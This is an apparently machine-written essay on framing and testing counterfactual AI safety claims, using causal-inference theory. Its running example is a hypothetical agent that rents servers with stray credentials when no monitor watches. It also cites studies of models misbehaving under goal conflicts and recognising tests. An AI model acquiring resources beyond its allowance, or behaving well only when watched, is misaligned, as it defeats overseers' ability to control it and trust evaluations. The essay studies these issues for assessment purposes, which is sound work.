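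Changing how closely someone seems to be watching can have the same side effect. Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of 11 test environments independently and collected 628,653 samples. One feature, whether the environment implied that humans would review the AI's actions, had weak and inconsistent effects on unsanctioned behavior. Giving a model a goal, or a goal that conflicted with the humans', increased such behavior in 92% of the cases where it had a large effect.

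The researchers then analyzed what made the Claude 4.5 models mention being in a test. Implied review had an effect comparable to that of goal conflicts and threats, which surprised the researchers because the environments often discussed conflicts and threats at length. These effects changed the odds by at most a factor of about two, roughly the difference between 33% and 50%. So an experimenter who changes only the apparent oversight may also change how often the model thinks it is in a test.

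Another hazard is that the same study's results come from situations selected to produce bad behavior. In the first versions of the environments, the researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behavior, so they modified the environments until some appeared. They took precautions, such as trying out each modification on randomly chosen models and settings, but they are still unsure how well the results carry over to ordinary situations.

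Telling an agent that the situation is real doesn't seem to convince it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that system prompts describing a real deployment didn't effectively persuade models that they were dealing with real users. Whatever the system prompt said, text written in the style of AI researchers raised the rate at which models judged the situation to be an evaluation, by 13% to 27%.

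Making the test more like real use works better. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), simulated deployments produced rates of evaluation awareness much closer to those in production than traditional evaluations did.

Deliberately varying the cues that suggest a test gives better evidence about what suspicion changes than keeping only the runs where the agent voiced no suspicion. Those runs may differ in other ways. For example, the agent may have been less attentive in them, and so less likely to notice the credentials too. The assessor also has to decide whether the claim concerns an agent that believes the opportunity is real or one that believes whatever it would naturally believe on finding it.

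### Writing the antecedent out

The following template separates the choices hidden in "if able to". The right-hand column fills it in for the agent in the sandbox.

| Part of the claim | What to specify | Sandbox example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Weights, tools and instructions, including any goals; or the training methods, if the claim covers future models | The agent from last night's run, with nothing about it changed |
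| Occasion | A particular past run or a class of future ones, and the task | Last night's run, a routine task (T = 0) |
| Opportunity | Each new means of acquiring resources, with its limits | Working credentials to rent servers, with no spending limit (K = 1) |
| Oversight | Whether a monitor is on, off or left to its usual rule, and whether it watches or blocks | No monitor (M = 0) |
| Knowledge | Whether the agent notices the opportunity, and whether it suspects a test | It has read the credentials and believes they are real (B = 0) |
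| Origin | How the opportunity arises, and which earlier facts may differ | A faulty script issues the credentials; nothing earlier that bears on the agent or its task differs |
| Several ways | Whether the claim covers every combination, or an average with stated weights | One combination only |
| Consequent | What counts as acquiring resources, by when, and with what probability | Renting any server during the run |

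With these entries, "the system would not acquire resources if able to" becomes "If a faulty script had given this agent working credentials with no spending limit during last night's routine task, no monitor had been on, and the agent had read the credentials and believed they were real, it would not have rented any server during the run." In the sandbox this sentence is false, because R = 1.

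## Deciding whether the causes of the opportunity change too

Suppose the claim about last night's run specifies only "if the agent had had credentials", and the monitor follows its usual rule. A developer might reply that the agent gets credentials only for infrastructure work, so if it had had them, it would have been doing infrastructure work with a monitor watching, and it would have behaved. In this *backtracking reading*, the causal laws stay fixed, and earlier conditions change to make the antecedent true.

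In the sandbox, the equations are the laws, and under them K can equal 1 only in an infrastructure task. Such a task comes with a monitor, so R = 0 and the safety claim is true. Pearl's rule leaves the task unchanged and gives R = 1, as before.

People argue this way about ordinary events too. In *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, Vandenburgh retells a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Smith stands on top of a building, about to jump, but changes his mind. One friend says that Smith would have died if he had jumped. Another friend, Beth, says that Smith has no wish to die, so he would have jumped only if there had been a net, and he would have lived. The friends can agree about Smith's character and gravity but still disagree about which earlier facts may change. The developer who appeals to the operator's rule is reasoning like Beth.

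### Choosing among possible pasts

The sandbox equations leave only one way for K to be 1. Most models leave several, so a backtracking rule has to say which changes to consider. Von Kügelgen and colleagues, who gave the first general formal account of backtracking in structural causal models, illustrate the problem with three equations:

- X := U_X
- Y := X + U_Y
- Z := X + Y + U_Z

The variables U_X, U_Y and U_Z are exogenous. Someone observes X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, which implies that U_X = 1, U_Y = 1 and U_Z = −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3? An intervention replaces the equation for Y with Y := 3 and keeps the exogenous values, so Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Backtracking keeps the equation for Y, so X and U_Y now have to add up to 3. They can do so in infinitely many ways, including these:

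| How Y comes to be 3 | U_X | U_Y | X | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention on Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Backtracking, only U_Y changes | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Backtracking, only U_X changes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Backtracking, both change equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Changing only U_Y gives the same answer as the intervention because U_Y affects the rest of the model only through Y. U_X also affects Z by another path, so changing it gives a different answer.

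To choose among these possibilities, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a *backtracking conditional*, written P_B(U* | U). For each actual setting of the exogenous variables, it gives a probability to every alternative setting U*. The calculation then has three steps:

1. **Cross-world abduction.** Multiply P(U) by P_B(U* | U) to get a probability for each pair of an actual and an alternative setting. Discard the pairs whose actual setting doesn't produce the observed facts or whose alternative setting doesn't produce the antecedent, and rescale the rest to add up to 1.
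2. **Marginalization.** Add up the probabilities over the actual settings, which leaves a distribution over alternative settings alone.
3. **Prediction.** Put the alternative settings into the original equations and read off the probability of the consequent.

In the example, let the backtracking conditional give U_X and U_Y normal distributions centered on their actual values, with variances σ_X² and σ_Y². A larger variance means that the variable changes more easily. If r = σ_X²/σ_Y², the expected value of Z is 3 + r/(1 + r). When both variables change equally easily, r = 1 and the expected value is 3.5. It approaches 3 if U_X is much harder to change than U_Y, and 4 if U_Y is much harder to change than U_X.

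The backtracking conditional therefore plays the same role as Lewis's ranking of worlds, and the modeler has about as much freedom in choosing it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that it should normally favor alternatives close to the actual setting. They also allow a conditional that ignores what actually happened and uses the prior probabilities P(U), as well as mixtures of the two kinds.

In the original sandbox this choice makes no difference, because every alternative with K = 1 also has T = 1 and therefore R = 0. It matters once the model includes the faulty script. Let F = 1 if the script malfunctions and issues credentials, so that K := T or F. If we weight the alternatives by the earlier frequencies (4% of runs for infrastructure tasks and 1% for malfunctions) and keep D = 1, the backtracking conditional gives acquisition a probability of 0.2, the same as Lassiter's weighting.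 If we weight them only by how many exogenous values change, a different task and a malfunctioning script are equally likely, and the probability is about 0.5.

The assessor should treat D separately and, for a verdict on last night's agent, keep it at its actual value. If the backtracking conditional also redraws D, and 30% of training runs produce an agent with D = 1, the figure of 0.2 falls to 0.06. The lower figure mostly describes agents that a different training run might have produced.

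Backtracking claims need less causal knowledge than interventional ones. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models agree on all backtracking counterfactuals if their equations have the same solution for every exogenous setting. In the original sandbox, M := T and M := K meet this condition, so an assessor doesn't have to find out which is correct. But the backtracking reading can't distinguish D = 1 from D = 0, and neither can the ranking that treats the operator's rule as unbreakable.

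Some antecedents have no backtracking solution. For example, "If the agent had had credentials during a routine task" contradicts K := T, so evaluating it in the original model requires an intervention.

### How far back to go

Other authors use a rule, rather than a probability distribution, to decide which changes count. Vandenburgh redefines an intervention as a change to exogenous values, never to equations. A counterfactual is true if its consequent holds after every *minimal* change that makes the antecedent true. A change is minimal if no smaller part of it would have been enough by itself. When the antecedent is already true, the rule changes nothing, so the theory keeps modus ponens, which Briggs's extension of Pearl's rule had to give up for nested counterfactuals.

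Without F, the only minimal change that gives the agent credentials is T = 1, and the safety claim is true. Adding F to the model makes F = 1 a second minimal change. R is 0 after the change to T and 1 after the change to F, so "the agent would refrain" and "the agent would acquire computing power" are both false.

Eric Hiddleston's 2005 theory is more selective. He considers only changes that are "as minor and as late as is lawfully possible". In his example, lighting the fuse of a ceremonial cannon has a 95% chance of causing an explosion, which produces a flash and a bang. Suppose someone lit the fuse and the cannon went off, and consider the claim that if there had been no flash, the fuse would still have been lit. The flash could be missing because nobody lit the fuse or because the cannon misfired. Vandenburgh's basic rule counts both possibilities, so the claim is false under that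 rule. Hiddleston counts only the misfire, because it comes later and leaves the fuse lit, so the claim is true under his theory.

A script malfunction in the sandbox corresponds to a misfire. It leaves the task and the monitor unchanged, so Hiddleston's rule gives R = 1, as Pearl's does.

| Rule | Without F | With F |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl | R = 1 | R = 1 |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | R = 0 | R = 1 with a probability that depends on the backtracking conditional |
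| Vandenburgh | R = 0 | Neither R = 0 nor R = 1 |
| Hiddleston | R = 0 | R = 1 |

All three backtracking rules support the safety claim without F, and none of them fully supports it with F, even though the malfunction affects only 1% of runs. A developer who relies on the backtracking reading therefore has to show that credentials can't reach the agent in any other way. This is hard to show because, as Vandenburgh points out, causal models almost never include every influence on a variable, so we should expect something like F to exist even if it is usually negligible.

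Halpern and Pass instead add the facts that should stay fixed to the counterfactual condition. In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have if hers hadn't arrived first. Suppose the closest world where Billy doesn't throw is one where Suzy doesn't throw either. The bottle then survives, and Billy's throw wrongly seems to have caused it to break. Adding the actual values of the exogenous variables to the condition rules out this world, because Suzy then still throws. Fixing only some of the earlier facts allows partial backtracking.

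This method suits safety reports because readers can see what stays fixed. For example, the condition "if the agent had had credentials and the task had still been routine" excludes the world in which the agent has an infrastructure task. The condition "if the same agent had had credentials, whatever its task" fixes D but leaves the task, T, open.

### Which reading people adopt

Psychologists have tested whether people backtrack, often by asking about a device with four components. Component A makes B and C operate, and either B or C is enough to make D operate. All four are operating, and the question is whether D would have operated if B had not. Under Pearl's rule it would have, because C would still have operated. Under Hiddleston's rule it would not have, because B could have been off only if A had been off, and then C would have been off too.

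Early results conflicted. In a 2005 study by Steven Sloman and David Lagnado, about 80% of participants followed Pearl's rule on this kind of question. In 2010, Lance Rips compared the two theories and found in his first three experiments that neither correctly predicted people's judgments about backtracking counterfactuals, according to the abstract on PhilArchive. He adapted Hiddleston's theory to allow for people weighing the minimal changes by their probability and sometimes guessing. Rips and Brian Edwards later found that people backtracked less when a component had "failed" than when it had "not operated", perhaps because "failed" suggests a fault in the component itself.

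Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, in *Back on track* (2013), suspected that the order of the questions explained part of the conflict. Sloman and Lagnado had always asked about the effect D before the cause A, while Rips and Edwards let participants choose the order, and most started with A. In their first experiment, 40 participants answered questions about eight devices in any order they liked. When B and C were both necessary for D, 24 of them backtracked fully and eight followed Pearl's rule.

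In the second experiment, each of 320 participants received one device and answered questions in a fixed order. The devices varied in whether D needed both B and C or just one of them, and in whether everything was initially on or off.

| Order of questions | Participants | Fully backtracked | Followed Pearl's rule | Fitted neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause first (A, C, D) | 160 | 36 | 42 | 82 |
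| Effect first (D, C, A) | 160 | 15 | 68 | 77 |

Asking participants about the cause first more than doubled the number who backtracked fully. About half of the participants fitted neither theory, and Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people think through one part of the system at a time instead of working out a whole alternative world.

Navarre, Quillien and colleagues reanalyzed these data with four models in *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning*. In the best model, people backtrack, and they have a 0.66 probability of treating each earlier answer as a settled fact. On this account, people who seem to follow Pearl's rule are backtracking too, but only as far as a nearby, unmentioned cause. In a firing squad example, they may suppose that a soldier ignored the order, which leaves the order unchanged. A reader who explains the agent's credentials by a script malfunction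 is doing the same thing.

How the antecedent comes about also matters. *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning* (Lucas and Kemp, 2015) proposes that each exogenous variable keeps its actual value with probability s, called *stability*, and otherwise takes a fresh value from its prior distribution. In the paper's example, someone cooks bacon on 90% of occasions, and cooking it sets off the smoke alarm 90% of the time. On this occasion, they cooked bacon and the alarm sounded. If somebody had disabled the alarm, the probability that there would still have been bacon is 0.95 with s = 0.5. If somebody had merely observed that the alarm was silent, it is 0.487.

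Lucas and Kemp tested the model with stories about hormones in mice. They recruited 111 people for the counterfactual questions and kept the 64 who correctly answered every question that the stories directly settled. In one story, hormone A causes B and B causes C, and a mouse has all three. Participants were more likely to say A would still have been present if a special food had blocked B than if a researcher had only observed that B was absent.

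In another story, A or B alone is enough to cause C. Both A and B are common in mice, but this mouse has none of A, B and C. Participants thought that if C had been present, A and B would each probably have been present, although one would have been enough. This counts against the idea that people consider only minimal changes. Across the experiments, a stability of 0.53 fitted the answers best, whereas Pearl's rule corresponds to a stability of 1 and treats every antecedent as an intervention.

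None of these studies used safety claims, but they give a reason to specify the intended reading. A regulator may be more likely to backtrack after reading how the operator issues credentials than after reading about the agent's behavior. "If the agent had had credentials" is more ambiguous than "if someone had given the agent credentials during the same task" or "if we had found the agent holding credentials".

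### Planted and naturally arising opportunities

Von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend backtracking for diagnosis, such as asking what must have gone differently for an agent to end up with credentials. But they consider interventions the right choice for advice. If a bank tells an applicant that earning $5,000 more would secure a loan, its prediction has to account for how the extra income would affect the applicant's savings.

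Planting an opportunity for an AI system tests the interventional reading, but forecasting its behavior in deployment requires modeling how opportunities arise. In the sandbox, the earlier variable Q, for planted credentials, can now feed into K, which is 1 whenever Q = 1 and otherwise follows K := T or F. Von Kügelgen and colleagues represent interventions in general the same way. Planting the credentials disconnects them from their usual causes, as do(K=1) does.

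Suppose an agent with D = 1 is run 1,000 times. In 40 runs, the task is infrastructure work, with credentials and a monitor. In another 10, the task is routine, but the script issues credentials by mistake. The remaining 950 runs are routine tasks without credentials.

| What the assessor measures | Runs where the agent acquires computing power | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All runs, after planting credentials in every one | 960 of 1,000 | 96% |
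| Runs where credentials arose naturally | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| All runs in ordinary operation | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |

All three rates are correct and describe the same agent. A safety case is flawed if it uses one of them to answer a question about another.

**Natural evidence for an interventional claim.** Suppose the script has never malfunctioned. The developer's logs then contain many runs with credentials and no acquisitions, and the developer concludes in the safety case that the agent doesn't acquire resources even when it can. This reassures a customer, who issues credentials for every task to save time but leaves the monitor on its old rule. The agent now acquires computing power on every routine task, or 96% of runs. The logs were accurate, and the safety claim was true on the backtracking reading. But the customer overrode the equation for K, so the interventional reading was the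 relevant one.

Vandenburgh describes the same mistake in monetary policy. Central banks usually set interest rates in response to economic conditions. A banker might reason that if the bank lowered rates, the conditions that usually lead it to do so would hold, and output would rise. But lowering rates doesn't create those conditions, just as issuing credentials doesn't turn on a monitor that responds only to the task.

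Using the planted rate of 96% to predict ordinary operation would overstate the risk almost a hundredfold. A developer might accept that as caution, but the same method can also understate the risk. A different agent might take extra computing power only when its task calls for it, so that R := K and not M and T. If an assessor plants credentials during routine tasks, with no monitor, this agent never uses them. In deployment, though, credentials come with infrastructure work, which does call for extra computing power. If the monitor breaks down in 5% of the 40 runs in every 1,000 that involve such work, the agent acquires computing power in two of them. A forecast based on the trial would be zero, because the trial covered only routine tasks.

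For a better forecast, the assessor lists the ways an opportunity can arise, multiplies the estimated frequency of each by the probability that the agent acquires resources under the accompanying conditions, and adds the products. For the original agent, infrastructure tasks contribute 0.04 × 0 and script malfunctions contribute 0.01 × 1, which gives the correct rate of 1%. The assessor can estimate the probabilities from planted trials if the trials reproduce the task and monitoring that would accompany the opportunity, but the frequencies have to come from knowledge of the operator's systems.

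The rule has two limits. A planted trial covers only the kinds of task in which the assessor plants something. Planting credentials in infrastructure runs changes nothing because the agent already has them, so a trial made up of such runs would appear to show perfect restraint. Planting must also leave the other equations unchanged, and it doesn't if the agent recognizes a test.

Some deployment questions concern opportunities that don't arise in the usual way. If an operator plans to issue credentials for all tasks from next month, the forecast is about an intervention. Planted trials across the expected mix of tasks are then the right evidence, and 96% is the right prediction for the original agent, provided it doesn't adapt to the new policy.

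Sometimes an opportunity arises by accident and works like a planted one. Vandenburgh notes that economists look for central bank decisions that differ from what economic conditions would lead people to expect, because these help separate the effect of the decision from that of the conditions. The ten runs with stray credentials are similar. If the script malfunctions for reasons unrelated to the task or the agent, those runs show what the agent does with unmonitored credentials, without an assessor having to stage them.

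## Finding which data could settle the claim

Two claims about the same agent can sound alike but need very different evidence. "Systems of this kind acquire resources when given credentials" is a rung-two claim, which an assessor can test by giving credentials to randomly chosen runs and counting how often the agent acquires resources. "This run, which behaved while monitored, would have misbehaved unmonitored" is a rung-three claim, which no experiment can test directly because the run has already happened with the monitor on. It therefore makes sense to identify a claim's rung before collecting data.

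### Which rung a claim is on

Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, place a claim on rung two if it depends only on how common each outcome would be under each condition taken separately. They place it on rung three if it depends on how the outcomes under different conditions are related in the same case, or on what would have happened to one individual.

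| Claim | Rung | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| "In the logs, unmonitored runs acquire resources more often than monitored ones." | One | Records of ordinary operation |
| "Without a monitor, this agent would acquire resources in 30% of runs." | Two | The rate in unmonitored trials |
| "Monitoring lowers the rate of acquisition by 20 percentage points." | Two | Two rates, which can come from different runs |
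| "Monitoring prevents acquisition in 20% of runs." | Three | What the same run would do with and without a monitor |
| "This monitored run would have acquired resources without the monitor." | Three | What one particular run would have done |

The third and fourth claims differ because a monitor could prevent acquisition in 30% of runs and provoke it in another 10%, and the rate would still fall by 20 points. Wu and Wang give a medical example in which a treatment raises survival from 40% to 60% in two groups of patients. In the first group it saves 20% of the patients and harms nobody, while in the second it saves 50% and kills 30%, a difference that a trial comparing survival rates can't detect.

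Some claims are on the border between rungs two and three. For example, an operator might ask how many of the runs it chose to monitor would have acquired resources without a monitor. This question combines the operator's actual choice to monitor with a hypothetical condition in which there was no monitor, so it is on rung three in Pearl's notation. Wu and Wang put it on rung two because it needs only a rate within one group. The same data would answer the question under either convention.

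Yang and Bareinboim (2025) point out in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* that an experiment called *counterfactual randomization* can measure such quantities. In the sandbox, the operator would record a decision about whether to monitor each run, and a coin toss would then determine whether the monitor came on. The runs that the operator had decided to monitor but that went unmonitored because of the coin toss would provide the answer.

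Recording the original choice can reverse a conclusion. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, patients choose between a human doctor and an AI system. Survival is 80% among those who choose the human and 90% among those who choose the AI. But if everyone saw the human doctor, 94% would survive, against 89% if everyone used the AI. An ordinary randomized trial would therefore support sending everyone to the human doctor. A trial that also recorded preferences would show that each group does better with the treatment it didn't choose. Survival among those who prefer the AI would rise from 90% to 98% with the human, and survival among those who prefer the human would rise from 80% to 85% with the AI.

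This method doesn't work for runs in which the agent *behaved* while monitored. A coin toss can override the operator's decision because the operator decides before the monitor comes on. But the agent's behavior under monitoring can't be known until the monitor has been on, and by then it is too late to leave it off for that run.

### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

A quantity is *identified* by some data and assumptions if it has the same value in every model compatible with them. Bareinboim and colleagues ask how often complete data from one rung identify everything on the rung above. They consider acyclic models whose variables take finitely many values. Two models with the same endogenous variables agree on a rung if every quantity on that rung has the same value in both. A higher rung *collapses* to a lower one, relative to a model S, if every model that agrees with S on the lower rung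 also agrees with S on the higher one.

The *Causal Hierarchy Theorem* states that the set of models in which any collapse occurs has Lebesgue measure zero. Lebesgue measure generalizes length, area and volume. To apply it, Bareinboim and colleagues group the models that agree on rung three and represent each group as a point whose coordinates are probabilities. The points with a collapse take up no volume in this space, just as a line takes up no area in a square. The rungs "almost always" stay distinct in the sense that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of a collapse.

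Collapse is still possible. Suppose a coin toss sets K, and R := K. Any model that matches this one in all observations and experiments also matches it on rung three, because R always copies K.

The first of the proof's two parts shows that rung two *never* collapses to rung one. If some variable in a model affects another, we can build a second model in which no variable affects another and a single exogenous variable produces all the correlations. If the original model has no such effects, we can add one that doesn't show up in observations. Either way, the two models fit the same logs but predict different results for some intervention.

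The second part shows that rung three almost never collapses to rung two. It takes two exogenous settings that lead to different values of some potential response and swaps those values with a small probability. Each outcome stays as common as before under each condition, so experimental results don't change, but the joint distribution of outcomes across conditions does. This swap is possible whenever the variables have a non-trivial probabilistic relationship, as they typically do.

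Two models can agree on every experiment and still disagree completely about a counterfactual. Bareinboim and colleagues compare two models of a treatment. In both, half the patients recover and half die, whether or not they are treated, so no experiment can distinguish the models. In the first model, the treatment does nothing. In the second, the patients who would recover with it are exactly those who would die without it. A patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway under the first model, but would certainly have survived without it under the second. Similarly, if monitoring makes no difference to the rate of acquisition in a trial, it could still change the outcome of individual runs.

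A particular safety claim may be answerable even if other questions on its rung aren't, because one unanswerable question is enough to prevent a collapse. The theorem holds for almost all models, but engineers don't draw systems at random, so software that follows fixed rules may be one of the exceptions.

The theorem also leaves room for assumptions, which can close the gap between rungs one and two without an experiment. In the earlier example of 1,000 sandbox runs, the agent acquired computing power in 20% of the runs where credentials arose naturally. To estimate the effect of issuing credentials in every run, an assessor can take the rate in those runs for each kind of task separately (100% for routine tasks and 0% for infrastructure tasks) and weight it by how common that task is:

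0.96 × 100% + 0.04 × 0% = 96%.

This matches the result of planting credentials in every run if the task meets the *back-door criterion*, meaning that credentials don't affect the task and the task accounts for everything that influences both credentials and acquisition. The calculation also needs the ten runs in which the faulty script issued credentials, because the logs contain no other routine runs with credentials. The result applies to this sandbox, and predicting the agent's choices in a new environment requires further assumptions.

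### Why experiments can't confirm the missing assumption

Going from rung two to rung three is harder. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a version of the theorem that doesn't depend on a measure and covers models with infinitely many variables. This partly answers the worry about particular claims, because the result applies to each of six standard rung-three quantities, including the *probability of sufficiency*. Here, that is the probability that an AI that behaved in a monitored run would have acquired resources if the run had been unmonitored.

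They show that the set of cases where experiments settle all rung-three questions is *meager*. A set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region that misses the set entirely, and a meager set is a countable union of such sets. This matters because of a link between topology and statistics. A hypothesis is *verifiable*, in the sense Ibeling and Icard use, if there is a sequence of tests with two properties:

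- When the hypothesis is false, the probability of wrongly accepting it stays below a fixed bound, however much data there is.
- When the hypothesis is true, the probability of accepting it approaches 1 as the data accumulate.

The verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets, and a meager set contains no nonempty open set. So nobody could verify that rung three had collapsed to rung two, even with data from every conceivable experiment and knowledge of the variables' order. Experiments therefore can't verify any assumption strong enough to derive arbitrary rung-three answers from experimental data. An assessor needs some other reason to believe the assumption, such as knowledge of how the system works.

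### Two models that fit every experiment

Suppose an assessor runs an agent many times with credentials and tosses a coin each time to decide whether to turn on the monitor. The agent acquires computing power in 10% of the monitored runs and 30% of the unmonitored ones. Let U, which is uniform between 0 and 1, stand for everything else that varies between runs, including the random numbers that help determine the agent's actions. Two models of the agent are:

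- **Model A:** it acquires if U < 0.10 when monitored, and if U < 0.30 when not.
- **Model B:** it acquires if U < 0.10 when monitored, and if 0.10 ≤ U < 0.40 when not.

Each model divides the runs into four kinds:

| With a monitor | Without a monitor | Share in model A | Share in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquires | Acquires | 10% | 0% |
| Acquires | Refrains | 0% | 10% |
| Refrains | Acquires | 20% | 30% |
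| Refrains | Refrains | 70% | 60% |

In both models, 10% of runs acquire with a monitor and 30% without one. Since a coin toss decides which runs have a monitor, the rates in the logs match those in the experiment. The models are therefore the same on rungs one and two. The swap used in the proof turns model A into model B by exchanging the unmonitored outcomes of two groups, each a tenth of all runs. In model A, one group would acquire with or without a monitor, and the other would refrain either way.

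In both models, the AI behaves in 90% of monitored runs. The share of these runs in which it would have acquired computing power if unmonitored is 0.20/0.90, or 22%, in model A and 0.30/0.90, or 33%, in model B.

No model that fits the experiment can give an answer outside this range. Let *a* be the share of runs that would acquire with or without a monitor. It can't be negative, and it can't exceed 0.10, because all of these runs acquire when monitored. The runs that acquire when unmonitored consist of this group and the group that acquires *only* when unmonitored, so the second group has a share of 0.30 − *a*. The answer is therefore

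(0.30 − *a*)/0.90, with 0 ≤ *a* ≤ 0.10,

which runs from 22% to 33%. These bounds are *sharp*, meaning that a model that fits the data attains each end. Models with other values of *a* attain everything in between. More runs would measure the 10% and the 30% more precisely but wouldn't narrow the range.

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived sharp bounds of this kind for trials, logs and combinations of the two. *Causality in the Can* (2024), which applies them to Diet Coke and fatness, writes out the general formula. For a randomized trial with an acquisition rate of r₁ when monitored and r₀ when not, it simplifies to

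max(0, r₀ − r₁) ≤ share that acquires only when unmonitored ≤ min(r₀, 1 − r₁).

Dividing by 1 − r₁ gives the answer for runs that behaved while monitored.

The two ends meet, and the range collapses, only if one of the rates is exactly 0% or 100%. For example, if the agent never acquired computing power when monitored, it would have behaved in every monitored run, and in 30% of those runs it would have acquired computing power if unmonitored. The four shares in the table add up to 1, so each possible set of shares is a point in a tetrahedron. The ends meet only along four of its edges, which have no volume.

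No finite number of clean runs can prove that a rate is exactly zero, but an assessor rarely needs an exact answer. If the monitored rate were 0.1%, the range would shrink to between 29.9% and 30.0%. A randomized trial therefore nearly settles the rung-three question for an agent that almost always behaves when watched, which is the kind that most worries evaluators.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

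The most common assumption is monotonicity, which means that a change works in only one direction. Here it means that monitoring never makes a run acquire resources when it would otherwise have refrained. Every run that acquires resources when monitored would then also do so when unmonitored, so *a* = 0.10 and the answer is 22%. Tian and Pearl show that this estimate is still a valid lower bound without monotonicity. Monotonicity is therefore the most flattering assumption for a developer, because it gives the smallest share of runs that behaved only because of the monitor.

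The assumption may also be false. An agent might take the monitor as a sign that someone has approved extra servers. Hsu and Arnesen found that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in similar real use, which suggests that signs of oversight don't always improve behavior. The assumption can fail by chance too. If a notice about the monitor appears in the agent's prompt, it might change an early choice of words and make the outcome either better or worse.

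**Association.** Wu and Wang review weaker alternatives, which specify how strongly the two outcomes go together. One is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of acquiring unmonitored for runs that would acquire when monitored with the odds for runs that wouldn't. Another is a positive association, which they describe as often reasonable in practice. Applied to the 10% and 30% rates, these assumptions give the following answers:

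| Assumption | Share of well-behaved monitored runs that would have acquired unmonitored |
|---|---|
| None | 22% to 33% |
| Monotonicity | 22% |
| Positive or no association | 22% to 30% |
| Odds ratio of 5 | 26% |
| Independence | 30% |

The experiment is compatible with every row. An assessor who doesn't know the odds ratio can try a range of values and report how the answer changes.

**More detailed data.** An assessor can sometimes narrow the range by recording more about each run. Suppose half the runs were routine tasks and half were infrastructure tasks, with these rates of acquisition:

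| Task | Monitored | Unmonitored | Share that acquires only when unmonitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Infrastructure | 20% | 10% | 0% to 10% |
| All runs | 10% | 30% | 25% to 30% |

The overall rates haven't changed, but the range for well-behaved monitored runs is now 28% to 33%, which excludes model A. The data also refute monotonicity, because monitoring makes acquisition more common in infrastructure tasks. If monitoring had lowered the rate for both kinds of task, the data would have been consistent with monotonicity but wouldn't have confirmed it.

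*Causality in the Can* gives a general version of this method for any measured variables that the change doesn't affect. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the bounds by excluding combinations of outcomes that are inconsistent with the known part of the causal diagram, when an assessor knows only part of it.

**Logs as well as a trial.** The range of 22% to 33% applies to runs where a coin toss turned on the monitor. In ordinary operation, whatever decides which runs have a monitor may also be related to what the agent would do. Suppose the monitor tends to crash during heavy jobs, which are also the jobs that tempt the agent to rent more servers. Out of 1,000 ordinary runs with credentials, the logs show:

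| | Acquired | Refrained |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 30 | 750 |
| Unmonitored | 200 | 20 |

A separate randomized trial on the same mix of jobs again gives a rate of 30% without a monitor, so about 300 of the 1,000 runs would acquire computing power if unmonitored. The logs account for 200 of these, and the other 100 must be among the monitored runs. At most 30 of them can be runs that acquired computing power despite the monitor, so between 70 and 100 are among the 750 that behaved. The probability that a well-behaved monitored run would have acquired computing power without the monitor is therefore between 9% and 13%. Establishing this range requires both the trial and the logs. Using the trial's range for ordinary runs would have overstated the figure, because the monitor's crashes had already removed many of the runs most likely to acquire computing power.

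Wu and Wang also describe recent methods that combine several experiments to identify the joint distribution of outcomes when each outcome has only a few possible values.

**Outcomes measured on a scale.** Stronger conclusions are possible if the outcome is an amount instead of a yes or no. Suppose the agent's use of server time is spread evenly from 0 to 10 hours when monitored and from 0 to 30 hours when not. One monitored run used 4 hours, which is 40% of the way up its range. *Rank preservation* assumes that the run would hold the same position without a monitor, so it would have used 12 hours. But the trial results would also fit a model in which the ranks are reversed, so that the runs that used the least time when monitored would use the most without a monitor, and this run would have used 18 hours.

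Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, extend this idea to whole models. Two models are *exogenously isomorphic* if they share a causal order and we can translate each exogenous variable of one into its counterpart in the other. The translation has to pair the values one to one, preserve their probabilities and leave the results of the equations unchanged. Chen and Du prove that isomorphic models agree on every question on rung three. They then give conditions that guarantee an isomorphism:

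- The models have the same causal order and the same observational distribution.
- The exogenous variables are independent of each other.
- Each variable always rises with its own exogenous variable, or always falls with it, whatever the values of its causes. (For a variable with several components, a similar condition applies to each component in turn.)

Under these conditions, observations alone identify all of rung three, even if an assessor doesn't know the equations. The third condition excludes the reversed ranks. But the theory requires continuous variables, so it doesn't cover a yes-or-no outcome such as R. Four hours of server time corresponds to one value of the exogenous variable, whereas knowing that the agent refrained in a monitored run shows only that U was at least 0.10. An assessor who can choose what to record therefore has a reason to record how much computing power the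 agent acquired, as well as whether it acquired any.

### Dawid's objection

Some statisticians think claims like these have no place in science. Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, objects that nobody can observe counterfactual outcomes or check the assumptions about them, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. Models A and B, for example, make the same prediction for every experiment on new runs, so no such experiment could show whether 22% or 33% is correct.

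Dawid instead treats causal questions as decision problems. An operator deciding whether to keep the monitor can compare a 10% rate of acquisition with a 30% rate, and models A and B support the same choice. Dawid continues to defend this approach in *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2024), a reply to Thomas Richardson and James Robins.

Researchers also disagree about what these claims describe. Wu and Wang explain that Pearl's method for individual cases treats what each individual would do under each condition as fixed, whereas Dawid treats it as random. If nothing about a monitored run determined what the agent would have done without the monitor, "this run would have misbehaved" would be neither right nor wrong, and we could only give the probability that the agent would have misbehaved.

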